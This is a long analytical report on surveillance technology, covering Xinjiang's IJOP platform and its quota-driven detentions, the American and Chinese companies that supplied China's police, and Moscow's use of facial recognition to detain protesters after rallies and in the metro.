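The police opened criminal proceedings of some kind against only about 4 per cent of the people they locked up that week, so even the authorities did not treat the great majority of them as criminal suspects. The bulletin has no figure for people whom officials had checked and found harmless. Some of the missing 419 may belong in that group. But the phrase "temporarily unable to be detained" suggests that officials were expected to detain nearly everyone on the list and had to account for those they could not.

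The bulletin explains why they could not. Some people had moved, some phones were in false names, and some ID cards belonged to dead people. Officials also found public employees and university students "difficult to handle". The command told officials to try harder and described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks". A missing record therefore made a person more suspect. So did having several tags, because the command told officials to use harsher measures as a person's tags accumulated.

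A leaked Ürümqi police database that The Intercept described in 2021 includes a report on an investigation involving several members of a family. The police sent one couple to a re-education camp and transferred another couple to a different police bureau. The report does not record what happened to the second couple after the transfer.

### Is this prediction?

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor that built the IJOP, announced in 2016 that it would flag unusual behaviour to predict terrorism. The system's rules pick out people who differ from a norm or who know someone who does, and officials treat the difference as a danger. Neither the app nor the leaked documents contain a prediction of a specific event, such as a violent attack within the next year, that someone could later check.

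Even a far better system would produce mostly false alerts, for the same reason that a metro camera produces so many. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Suppose that 1,000 of them were planning violence and that the software could flag 90 per cent of the plotters but only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 plotters and about 130,000 other people, so more than 99 per cent of the alerts would be wrong. The real rules are much broader and cover having a relative abroad, using WhatsApp and being young.

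Detention also prevents anyone from learning whether a prediction was right. If the police hold a man for a year and he attacks nobody, they can say that the camp prevented an attack, and nobody can prove otherwise. Testing the predictions would have required leaving some flagged people free and seeing what they did, which the authorities had no intention of doing.

James Mulvenon, the specialist who examined the China Cables for ICIJ, describes the IJOP as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement and calls it a "cybernetic brain". He may be right about the ambition, since CETC opened a laboratory in Ürümqi with police researchers in 2017, and researchers linked to CETC and the Xinjiang police have written about predicting a person's threat level from electricity use. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system uses such methods, but it found mostly simple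 rules in the app. A more advanced program might not have predicted threats much better, because the police records it would learn from mainly show whom officials had detained before.

Quotas make "prediction" an even less suitable word. Sidik and five other former officers and administrators told Kang that Xinjiang officials set quotas for arrests. An official who worked with the IJOP also described quotas to Human Rights Watch in 2019. The official said that they at first arrested people who had spread terrorism videos or taken part in riots. Then every area received a quota, "and so we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours. If officials know how many people they must arrest before they know what anyone has done, the software mostly helps them meet the quota.

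It was dangerous for an official to dismiss even an absurd alert. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct". Officers had good reason to doubt this. A software bug once put hundreds of people in the high-risk group, and engineers rushed to fix it so that the authorities could release them. A former police officer found, when he checked people's ID cards, that cameras had often misidentified them.

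The IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss at first thought her name was on the list by mistake, but he looked her up, found the entry and told her that she would end up in the camps. She was later sent there. He could easily have vouched for her, but officials who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves. The system also flagged a young police officer who had sent many people to the camps, and Liu Yuliang, a civil servant, had to help arrest him. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so supervisors can see who is falling behind.

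Some officials disobeyed quietly. One told Human Rights Watch that by the time of the interview nobody was doing the checks properly. If the platform had lost track of a villager, an official would go to his house and ask whether he had been working in the fields for the past few days without going anywhere else. If he said yes, the official recorded that as the result of the investigation. Officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious any more, partly from exhaustion and perhaps partly from conscience.

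This probably spared some people from the camps. It also meant that the platform was filling up with answers officials had more or less made up, so its later alerts rested on worse data. The forms were too harsh when the authorities were filling quotas and too lenient afterwards, and in both periods they were a poor guide to who was dangerous.

Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks the apparent randomness is useful to the state, because people live in fear when they don't know when they are "not OK". But pressure on officials to produce large numbers would have had much the same result, so this usefulness does not prove that anyone designed the system to be inaccurate.

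### Petitioners and other "key persons"

Outside Xinjiang, police use similar methods on a smaller share of the population. They keep blacklists of "key persons", whose movements they monitor and restrict. Recent procurement records refer to "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons", according to Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026). Kang found that tens of thousands of people cannot leave their province, or in some cases their home.

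The Yangs are farmers in Jiangsu, in eastern China. In 2009 local authorities ordered them and more than 300 other families off their land, which developers wanted for lakeside apartments and villas. The Yangs sued, and in June 2015 a judge ruled that the seizure was illegal. Within weeks police rounded up hundreds of human-rights lawyers across the country, and officials told the family that the judgment would be overturned. The Yangs have since tried to petition the central government in Beijing. Petitioning has a long history in China, and an official office receives the complaints.

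Yang Guoliang's family has tried to go to Beijing about 20 times in recent years. Their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, calls and messages go to the government, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. Masked men usually catch them, often before they have left. In February 2023 they reached the complaints office with a letter, but two days later police took them from their hotel and drove them home. In 2024 the authorities detained Yang's wife and younger daughter, who now face up to ten years in prison for disrupting the work of the state. Yang lives alone in the last house left standing. According to the criminal charges he received in April 2025, stopping the family's "abnormal petitioning" cost about $37,000.

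"Prediction" is a much better word here. A man who has gone to Beijing to complain many times and buys another ticket is very likely to complain again, and the police usually predict this correctly. They do not need elaborate software for this, only access to the ticket sale in time to send someone to the station. The problem is that they use an accurate prediction to stop a family from handing in a letter.

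Police have applied the same approach to reporters. Chinascope, summarising a Deutsche Welle report from May 2026, describes a profiling system that tags some foreign correspondents and alerts the police as soon as they enter a district. The system also uses surveillance footage to map who associates with whom. NetAskari, the researcher who reported on the system, says in Annahar's *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that the police no longer need to follow journalists by car, because they can work out a journalist's itinerary from payments and tickets, then telephone the people the journalist hoped to meet.

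Other regions also appear to have bought Xinjiang's system. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for 281 million yuan, or nearly $43 million. Ningxia has China's largest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police there were using the system.

### The authorities' defence

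The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that Xinjiang has no detention camps, only vocational training centres where people learn Mandarin, law and job skills, and that trainees may go home regularly. It also said that thousands of terrorist attacks took place there between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it respects citizens' privacy, that Western countries use the same technology, and that the United States is "a true surveillance state".

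Riots in Ürümqi in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and attacks by Uyghurs from 2013 onwards killed dozens more in several cities. Any government would want to find people planning more attacks.

But a fall in attacks does not show that the IJOP chose the right people. Even if the authorities had detained a million of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims at random, they would have removed about one in 13 would-be attackers. They also took away passports, built checkpoints everywhere and put officials in people's homes, any of which might have prevented an attack. The claim that the training was voluntary is even harder to defend, because the operations manual in the China Cables requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes, and sets a minimum stay of one year.

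### The IJOP in 2025 and 2026

The evidence that the IJOP is still running is mostly indirect. By 2018 and 2019, officials were using its data for much more than detentions, including vetting applicants for police jobs and choosing politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. A government is unlikely to shut down a database that so many departments rely on, even after it has closed some camps.

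The police have kept buying surveillance equipment. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) examined more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for the Washington research group C4ADS. The Xinjiang records run to April 2025. Police bureaus were the main buyers, and their purchases included biometric systems that use AI. Kondi also lists predictive policing platforms as part of China's current surveillance system. A second C4ADS report, *Hardwired Repression* (2026), found American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang data-centre projects from 2024 and 2025.

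Many of the people detained earlier have not come home. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; China* (2026) estimates that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who acknowledged in August 2024 that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place". The Aksu and Karakax lists stop in 2018 and 2019, so they cannot show how many people the IJOP flags today or whether officials have become more willing to ignore it.

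## Who supplied China's police, and what did the suppliers know?

At a district office in Ürümqi, Kalbinur Sidik watched a click on "Push Alert" fill the screen with names. She also saw the Oracle, Microsoft and Intel logos appear on the computers. Sidik later told Kang that when she asked who had supplied it all, the official said they had spent heavily on foreign technology.

Chinese companies wrote the software that flagged people in Xinjiang, and the police preferred Chinese hardware. But the system depended on American databases and server software, and one of the Chinese developers had copied an American product. Some foreign suppliers had spent years planning systems with the police or their contractors. Others had sold parts to a distributor and may never have learned who ended up with them.

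### The leaked documents

Most of the evidence about the American companies comes from an Associated Press investigation by Kang and other reporters, published in September 2025. It took three years and more than 100 interviews. It began when Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist, obtained over 20,000 internal emails and a large database from Landasoft, the former IBM reseller. A second leak contained thousands of pages of classified blueprints, government papers and accounting ledgers from Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor that worked with IBM. A whistleblower took these out of China, and an intermediary gave them to the reporters.

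The reporters also collected hundreds of brochures, presentations and social media posts, often from the companies at police trade fairs. ChinaFile, an online magazine of the non-profit Asia Society, gave them more than 4,000 procurement bids. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) had analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and found that local governments across China were buying surveillance equipment. The systems were poorly coordinated, however, and it was unclear how well they worked.

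To check the Landasoft emails, the reporters looked up phone numbers, compared details with public information, and used Chinese corporate records to confirm that the company had resold IBM software. For the Huadi papers, the Associated Press asked three outside experts on Chinese surveillance, who all judged them authentic. One expert, Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM, said it was "effectively inconceivable" that the papers were not legitimate, because they matched hundreds of other government documents he had reviewed. No company called the papers forgeries in the replies included in the AP's articles.

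Other reports on Landasoft are less independent than they seem. The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021) used a Landasoft database that Grauer had obtained, and The Intercept shared police reports from it with the Xinjiang Documentation Project. Any flaw in what Grauer received might therefore appear in all three accounts.

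### IBM, Huadi and the Golden Shield

The Chinese government began planning the Golden Shield, its programme of police databases, soon after it crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. American companies including IBM, Cisco and Oracle won orders for it. IBM worked on the second phase with Huadi, a subsidiary of China's biggest missile contractor.

According to the 2009 blueprints, Huadi and IBM worked on national intelligence systems, including one for counter-terrorism, which the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's secret police, later used. One Huadi blueprint contains the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule" and describes databases that would track hundreds of thousands of people online. The intended targets included alleged terrorists, followers of the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and villagers the authorities considered troublesome.

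The papers also cover more ordinary police equipment. Huadi and IBM built a national fingerprint database. IBM, Oracle and the mapping company Esri sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software for a police map system. Such systems alert officers when a blacklisted person leaves a province, county or even village, which would help police keep petitioners like the Yangs away from Beijing. A leaked ledger shows police spent tens of millions of dollars on products from companies such as IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft to upgrade the Golden Shield.

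IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions". It said it had not contemplated misuse "decades ago" and did not know of any abuse of its older systems today. It also said it had never sold a "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" to the Chinese government "in violation of US law", which does not rule out a lawful sale. Microsoft found no evidence that it had "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" as part of the upgrades. Esri denied involvement but did not respond to the reporters' examples. Oracle would not comment on the record, and Huadi did not reply.

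IBM's reply is less convincing because the political aims were already in the blueprints in 2009. The phrase about Communist Party rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese official documents are full of such slogans and an American engineer might have skipped over it. The targets are harder to overlook, since people who design a database need to know whom it will contain. Still, the blueprint with the phrase came from Huadi, and Kang does not quote an IBM employee discussing it. The papers are strong evidence of what the project was for and somewhat weaker evidence of what particular people at IBM understood.

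Kang concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. Contracts, ledgers, advertisements and engineers' accounts show American products in nearly every part of the system, which is very good evidence for "built". The evidence for "designed" comes mostly from IBM's work with Huadi, and Chinese officials also took ideas from elsewhere. Human Rights Watch traces the "intelligence-led policing" model that the Ministry of Public Security began to adopt in 2003 to the British police of the 1990s.

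### From i2 to Landasoft

After the Ürümqi riots of July 2009, officials in Xinjiang met in secret and concluded that the police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the people they regarded as separatists and extremists. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government described this to the AP. The police already had systems from IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft, but the databases were not connected. Officials now wanted records from banks, railways and phone companies in one place, along with complete information on every suspicious person's relatives going back three generations.

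In a pamphlet from August 2009, a month after the riots, IBM mentioned them and offered to help the government "ensure urban safety and stability" and "prevent problems before they happen". In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program that helps investigators see how people, phones and accounts are connected. IBM promoted the program's ability to analyse Chinese social media and licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell it to China's police.

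According to the leaked emails, IBM's agents in China sold i2 to the Xinjiang police, the Ministry of State Security and other police forces during the 2010s. IBM says it has no record of any i2 sale to the Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang. It also says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and was not aware of any dealings between Landasoft and the Xinjiang bureau.

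The emails and IBM's denial may both be accurate. If a reseller buys licences and sells them on, the developer's books may list only the reseller, so a missing record is weak evidence of where the software went. IBM had licensed Landasoft to sell to the police, so it knew what kind of customer to expect and could have asked which forces were buying.

IBM says it had already ended its relationship with Landasoft, a former reseller, by April 2015, when Landasoft ran a booth at a closed exhibition in Xinjiang. There, Landasoft promoted its own software as a way to detain extremists before they caused trouble. It signed contracts with the Xinjiang police that autumn. "The platform is developed based on i2," a Landasoft project manager wrote in one of the emails, referring to IBM's software. If IBM's dates are right, Landasoft, rather than IBM, sold the software that police used in the mass detentions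 from late 2016 onwards, although Landasoft had copied it from IBM's product.

Even if IBM had stopped selling to the two Chinese regions with the worst reputation, it kept promoting i2 to police elsewhere in the country. An undated marketing presentation, apparently from 2018 based on its metadata, names the internet police in Shanghai and Guangzhou as users. IBM also held a conference in Beijing in 2018 to promote the program. By then, Chinese police were well known to use software against political critics.

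Landasoft also kept using American products. It bought software from Pivotal, a cloud company, and in 2018 opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure because it wanted to sell more cloud services to the police. Amazon Web Services said Landasoft "consumed very limited cloud services for a brief period" and did not use them for the Xinjiang software. Microsoft said Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, since retired, and that any data had been deleted. Both explanations are plausible, because anyone with a credit card can open such an account. Broadcom, which now owns Pivotal, did not comment on the record, and Landasoft never replied.

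### Who built the IJOP?

Human Rights Watch and Kang give different accounts of who supplied the IJOP. Human Rights Watch cites procurement notices that name Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, a wholly owned subsidiary of the state military contractor CETC. Kang writes that Landasoft's software "powered" the system and does not mention CETC.

| Part of the system | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The IJOP platform | Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, owned by CETC | Government procurement notices |
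| The officials' phone app | Hebei Far East Communication (HBFEC), owned by CETC when it developed the app | Copyright notice and digital certificate in the app |
| Some of the equipment | Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary | A contract from 2017 |
| Software that tagged residents and compiled files on them | Landasoft | Leaked emails, a copy of the software, interviews |
| A reporting app and database for the Ürümqi police | Landasoft | The leaked database |

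The two accounts fit together if CETC was the integrator and Landasoft supplied software that worked with the same records. This is an inference, but the Ürümqi files support it. According to The Intercept, the files refer to the IJOP as a separate platform that sends orders, or "pushes", to the police. Screenshots from a police phone show one app for sending in reports and another that linked to the IJOP. In one case, officers in Ürümqi received an IJOP order to investigate a chat group about free holidays because many of its members were relatives of prisoners. The officers' report on the investigation ended up in the Landasoft database.

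Other evidence points to a larger role for Landasoft. Sidik saw Landasoft's program, which had the "Push Alert" button. The program may have picked the names itself or displayed names that CETC's platform had already chosen. Arrangements could also have varied by place, since the leaked database mainly covers Ürümqi, while Kashgar was one of the first areas to use the IJOP.

How closely IBM is connected to the detentions depends on what Landasoft's program did. If it selected people for detention, a copy of an American product was used for some of the most harmful work in the system. If it mainly stored and displayed information, IBM's connection is more distant. A contract between CETC and Landasoft might show which it did. CETC and HBFEC did not answer when Human Rights Watch wrote to them, and Landasoft did not respond to The Intercept or the AP.

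### What the sales material reveals

Few suppliers left evidence as direct as the Huadi blueprints, but for many there is evidence in their advertisements. IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate used the Communist Party's vocabulary in their sales pitches. Besides "key persons", that vocabulary includes "stability maintenance", a euphemism for social control, and "abnormal gatherings", which covers protests.

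Some of the oldest evidence concerns Cisco. Documents leaked in 2008 showed that it regarded the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity, and they quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong, a banned religion, an "evil cult". In a presentation from the same year that the AP reviewed, Cisco said its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. That claim is about finding web pages and does not show that Cisco helped the police find the people who wrote them. But Cisco must have known that its customer was looking for Falun Gong material, because it gave a success rate for finding it.

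Cisco disputes the allegations, which Falun Gong followers have taken to court, and says it is committed to human rights. It argues that the case could "open the floodgates" to lawsuits over the legal export of off-the-shelf goods. A network router is an off-the-shelf product, but the presentation weakens Cisco's argument by promoting the products for a particular political task.

Dell boasted on its official WeChat account in 2016 that its services helped the internet police in "cracking down on rumormongers". In 2019 it advertised a "military-grade" laptop with "all-race recognition", which it had developed with the surveillance company Yitu for the Chinese police. The phrase could mean that the software recognises people of every race equally well, which would be a selling point given the error rates NIST has found, or that it tells races apart. Dell told the Associated Press that it conducts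 "rigorous due diligence" to comply with US export controls, which does not explain the phrase. The company also hosted an industry summit in Ürümqi in 2019, when the mass detentions were well under way.

Makers of simpler products used similar language. HP said in 2013 that it had sold the Chinese police "digital fencing", which raises an alarm when somebody strays out of an area. In 2022 Toshiba wrote that its hard drives could help police "identify and control suspicious" or "blacklisted" people. A Toshiba sales director told the AP that the drives were "optimized and adapted for security systems", but neither HP nor Toshiba itself responded to the AP's questions.

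A sales team in Beijing may well have copied such phrases from a police tender without anyone at head office reading them. That would be a fair excuse for a chief executive but a weaker one for the company, which paid the people who wrote the advertisements and hoped to profit from them. Many of the items the reporters collected were labelled "internal", so the companies meant to keep at least some material from the public. A later section covers whether an advertisement can also prove what a product was for.

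### Parts sold through somebody else

Evidence of what component makers knew tends to be weaker because a part may pass through several companies before it reaches the police. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* found that security bodies in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 hard drives from Seagate and Western Digital in early to mid 2022. A distributor could fill orders of that size from stock without telling the manufacturer, so the purchases alone would be weak evidence that either company knew about them. The evidence against Seagate is stronger because it advertised directly to the Chinese police that same year.

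Oracle also sold through resellers. Mara Hvistendahl's *How a Chinese Surveillance Broker Became Oracle's Partner of the Year* (2021), an investigation for The Intercept, describes two of them. Great Wall Computer Software and Systems advertised its work for the Ministry of Public Security and worked on a border surveillance system that used Oracle databases. Sinobest used Oracle's own Cloud Marketplace to offer a "police integrated information system" that runs on Oracle's technology, so Oracle almost certainly had the means to find out about the product.

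Nvidia and Intel partnered with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to cameras, including cameras in Xinjiang and Tibet, until US sanctions stopped them. Chip makers can usually say that they are further from the customer, but one that helps a camera company develop its product knows more about the result than one that only sells chips. In a post from 2013 or later, Nvidia also said that a Chinese police institute used its chips for surveillance research. Nvidia told the AP that it does not make surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China, but it did not say whether it had in the past.

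### Software that labels faces as Uyghur

Labelling a person's ethnicity is a different task from recognising them. Sfera recognised Ivanov by comparing his face with a stored photograph. To label ethnicity, developers train a neural network on images of faces already sorted into ethnic groups, so that it can predict the group of a new face. The police can then set the system to send an alert whenever the prediction is "Uyghur", without needing a watchlist or anyone's name or photograph.

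The software will also mislabel people. In an eastern Chinese city where one passer-by in 1,000 is Uyghur, a program that mislabelled only 1 per cent of the others as Uyghur would send about ten false alarms for every correct one.

A Huawei report from January 2018, which became public in December 2020, describes a test of face-recognition software from Megvii, a Chinese AI company, on Huawei's equipment. It lists a "Uyghur alarm" among the functions that passed. Huawei said that it had supplied general-purpose equipment and that the function had only been tested, never used in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups. The report does not show that any police force used the alarm, but the fact that the function passed is hard to reconcile with Megvii's statement.

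Other evidence against Megvii is weaker. Human Rights Watch reported that the IJOP app used the company's Face++ software to compare faces with identity photographs, but later corrected the claim.

Dahua, one of China's largest camera makers, faced similar accusations in early 2021, when documents surfaced offering police real-time warnings about Uyghurs. Dahua denied ever developing products to target an ethnic group. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Dahua's competitor Uniview had supplied the government with Uyghur-tracking software and had hundreds of surveillance projects across China, including some in Xinjiang and Tibet.

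The evidence about Hikvision is more recent. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports IPVM findings that contradict the company's denials. It also describes how the authorities installed tens of thousands of Hikvision cameras across Xinjiang during the mass arrests, including at mosques and camps. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, which campaigns for comprehensive sanctions on Hikvision, links the company's cameras and software to the IJOP in its *Surveillance Tech Series*. The procurement records support that link, showing that Hikvision won a contract to equip the platform.

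A company that sells ordinary cameras can claim not to know whom the police will watch, but the maker of a Uyghur alarm cannot credibly do so, because somebody has to choose the category, collect the faces and check that the label is right. The makers have therefore mostly denied that the function exists, that anyone used it or that they designed it to identify Uyghurs.

Police in Xinjiang have less use than police elsewhere for software that guesses ethnicity from faces, because Chinese identity cards already state the holder's ethnicity. Landasoft's customers could sort people by ethnicity without analysing faces. The Ürümqi database repeatedly uses a code that selects Uyghurs in the same search as terrorists and former convicts, and it has no code for the Han majority.

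### What changed after 2019

American sales to China's police slowed considerably from 2019, after an outcry over Xinjiang and a series of US sanctions. That October, Washington restricted exports to Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and Yitu, among others. IBM suspended its business with Huadi. Thermo Fisher, an American biotechnology company that had sold DNA equipment to the Xinjiang police, announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling and servicing it there. But the AP reports that the company's sales ended in 2021 in Xinjiang and in 2024 in Tibet.

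Many companies kept dealing with the Chinese police or their suppliers in other ways, as the AP found.

| Company | Sales or promotion after 2019 | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dell and VMware | Sold cloud software and storage to police, and to bodies that gave police data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022 | Dell cited its due diligence; VMware's current owner, Broadcom, did not comment on the record |
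| Nvidia | Posted in 2022 that two Chinese surveillance firms used its chips for patrol drones and for identifying people by their walk | Those relationships have ended |
| Intel | Remained a partner of Hisign, a fingerprint company that had sold to the Xinjiang police, until 2024, according to Chinese media | No technical work with Hisign since 2024; would "act swiftly" on "credible misuse" |
| Western Digital | Promoted its partnership with Uniview at a police trade fair in 2024, months before the US sanctioned Uniview | Follows the relevant laws |
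| Seagate | Promoted drives to police through a Chinese security trade association in 2025 | Follows the relevant laws |
| Thermo Fisher | Promoted DNA kits at a police trade show in 2025 | Its kits cannot distinguish specific ethnic groups |

Until the AP contacted Thermo Fisher in August 2025, the company's website described the kits as "designed" for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". That description may be consistent with the company's reply, because a kit can work well on Uyghur DNA without being able to pick out Uyghurs. Still, the wording was odd for a company that had already left Xinjiang over its ethics policy.

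Police databases last for many years, so American products can stay in use, and be maintained, after their makers stop selling to the police. Engineers told Kang that foreign software had been irreplaceable in Xinjiang because it performed well and was compatible with the American systems already there. Contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products remain common across China, and outside firms often do the work. The police systems that track the Yangs still contain equipment from IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco and Seagate, according to maintenance contracts from 2025.

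Some new projects still specify American parts. In *Hardwired Repression*, C4ADS describes a contract from October 2024 for a "smart campus" at a vocational school in Yanqi, Xinjiang. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US, British, Canadian, Australian and EU sanctions, runs the school. For about $113,000, the school ordered 15 Hikvision face-recognition devices, ten for building entrances and five for the canteen. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify one in less than 0.2 seconds. When a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph. Ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards handle the face recognition.

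These are ordinary consumer parts that fall below the performance threshold for US export controls. C4ADS warns against drawing general conclusions from its case studies, and one school's order does not show how much American equipment the police buy.

Chinese suppliers now dominate the market. Kondi found that police and other buyers in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong rely largely on domestic distributors, above all the three biggest telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment despite American sanctions on both. Foreign companies are still in the supply chain, but a boycott by all of them would hurt the Chinese police far less today than in 2009, when IBM and Huadi were planning the second phase of the Golden Shield.

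## How have the Russian police used facial recognition against protesters?

Russian police used to arrest most protesters at the protest itself. In 2021 they began letting large numbers of protesters go home and detaining them days or months later. In 2022 they also began stopping people in the Moscow metro before a protest could start.

Moscow connected about 3,000 cameras to live facial recognition in September 2017. During the 2018 World Cup, police in several cities detained about 180 people with the help of some 500 cameras running NtechLab's FindFace, according to a Rostec executive cited by OVD-Info. By September 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition, according to the European Court of Human Rights. Many of them cover the entrances to apartment blocks, so police can use the network to find out where somebody lives as well as who was at a rally.

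### Detention after the rally

On 21 April 2021, people rallied across Russia for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Police had detained thousands at protests that winter, but in Moscow this time they used no violence and mostly left the crowd alone. A few days later, they started knocking on doors. On Sunday 25 April, officers came to the dormitory room of Artem Pugachev, a student. They held him for two days, and a court then jailed him for ten days. The evidence was ordinary city camera footage of people walking along a street, which froze when Pugachev came into view and turned his face to the camera.

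OVD-Info collected many accounts of such detentions. A rock-climbing instructor got a call from an unknown man who said he wanted to enrol his child and arranged to meet her. Plain-clothes officers were waiting for her at the meeting. Police detained others at work, in cafés and on railway platforms, and took one person out of a school lesson.

Previously, police had usually detained only one or two people after a protest, often activists whom officers knew by sight. OVD-Info counted 219 such detentions in 2018. In the far-eastern region of Khabarovsk, it recorded 121 between July and early December 2020, almost twice as many as at the protests themselves. In 2021 it counted at least 454 across Russia, 363 of them after the April rally. Most protesters still escaped punishment, since even by the official estimate, about 6,000 people protested in Moscow that day.

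Waiting to be charged adds to the punishment, since the authorities have a year to bring a charge under the main article on public rallies and someone who attended one can spend months expecting a visit. Oleg Yurasov went to a rally in January 2021. Police detained him that September, and a court fined him 150,000 roubles. OVD-Info also points out that officials can time hearings so that separate protests count as "repeated" violations, which carry heavier penalties.

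Police have photographed detainees at stations since at least 2012, but these pictures don't explain most of the 2021 cases. Of 164 people who told OVD-Info that police or courts had cited images of them from the April rally, only 37 had been detained at protests before, and police had photographed just 16 of those. The case files instead contain passport and social-card photographs, some from documents that were no longer valid, so police could find people with no history of protest almost as easily as regular protesters.

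Police released 33 of the 164 detainees without a charge sheet, some because of technical problems and others because officers could not match them to the person in the video. Officers took one man off a train, then could not establish from four videos whether he had been at the rally. Another man's lawyer had to bring two witnesses to show that his client had been elsewhere. The releases suggest that police sometimes detained people first and checked the match afterwards, although the release rate of one in five is not an error rate for the software.

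### What the court files contain

Masri reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases in an investigation that Reuters published in March 2023. Most of the camera-assisted arrests she found date from 2021. A graphic from the investigation, *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, shows that in most cases that relied on surveillance, police had used footage from the city's Department of Information Technologies. Some case files describe officers comparing passport photographs with the footage, and several explicitly mention a facial recognition algorithm.

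The review is therefore much better evidence that police used cameras than that they used face-matching software in any particular case. An officer can also recognise someone by eye, and the file could show the same circled face in a crowd. But OVD-Info also found screenshots with the algorithm's name along the bottom, and eight cases that cite PARSIV, a video-analysis module in the city's camera system. One of these cases concerned Dmitry Ivanov, who ran the Telegram channel "Protest MSU". The software gave him a similarity score of 77.87 per cent although he was wearing a medical mask.

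Defendants rarely won. Courts upheld about 90 per cent of the 153 guilty rulings that people appealed. OVD-Info found six cases with signs of facial recognition that were closed in the first half of 2021, all by one judge in the Moscow suburb of Zelenograd on a single day. Other judges tended to accept the police account. The Moscow City Court reasoned that the city's video storage system could not establish anyone's identity because it held no names and no biometric data such as height or iris patterns. But the police have the names and need only a face to compare with their passport files.

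Contracts that the authorities published in 2022 name four face-matching products in the capital's system. Masri traced American chips to three of the developers.

| Software | Developer | American chips | Developer's response to Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Platform | VisionLabs, owned by the Russian mobile operator MTS | Nvidia graphics processors | Supplies Moscow through a third party |
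| FindFace | NtechLab, part-owned by Rostec from 2018 | Nvidia graphics processors | The metro no longer uses it as of 2022 |
| FaceSDK | Tevian, founded by staff at Moscow State University | None reported | No reply |
| Kipod | Synesis, a Belarusian company | Intel processors | No comment |

Nvidia said its "brief engagement" with VisionLabs and NtechLab had ended before February 2022. In October 2022, Intel's website still carried a document describing how Synesis used Intel processors to improve Kipod "for law enforcement". The EU and Britain had imposed sanctions on Synesis almost two years earlier over the repression of activists in Belarus. Intel sold in Russia through distributors and suspended shipments after the invasion of Ukraine, but customs records show that at least $457 million worth of its products arrived there between April and October 2022. Reuters did not suggest that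 either chip maker had breached sanctions, and the records do not show that any of these chips went to the police.

### Detention before the protest

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Moscow police started using the metro cameras to keep people away from protests. OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions that year. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* breaks them down by date.

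| Date in 2022 | Occasion | People detained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Victory Day | 37 |
| 12 June | Russia Day | 43 |
| 22 August | National Flag Day | 41 |
| 22 September | The day after President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation | 9 |
| Other dates | | 11 |

Police made 121 of the 141 detentions on three patriotic holidays. One was Russia Day, when they stopped the reporter Pyotr Ivanov. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported at least 67 people detained nationwide that day, so the Moscow metro accounted for nearly two-thirds of them.

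Luba Krutenko, a 32-year-old architect with two earlier protest arrests, told Masri that police came to her home seven or eight times that March and April. When she stopped answering the door, an officer phoned to say police could check the entrance camera to see whether she was home. On 6 May, officers met her at the door of her train carriage as she returned from a holiday. Three days later, on Victory Day, police stopped her in the metro and said the camera by the payment gate had recognised her. An officer said there was a protest in the centre that day and police had a list of people to keep away from it. They released her after about three hours. She left Russia in September.

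On the same day, officers stopped Sergei Pinchuk, a courier, seconds after he entered the metro. He said they had a handheld device showing about ten pictures of him, apparently all taken by metro cameras on different dates. If he was right, the system stores or can retrieve earlier sightings of people.

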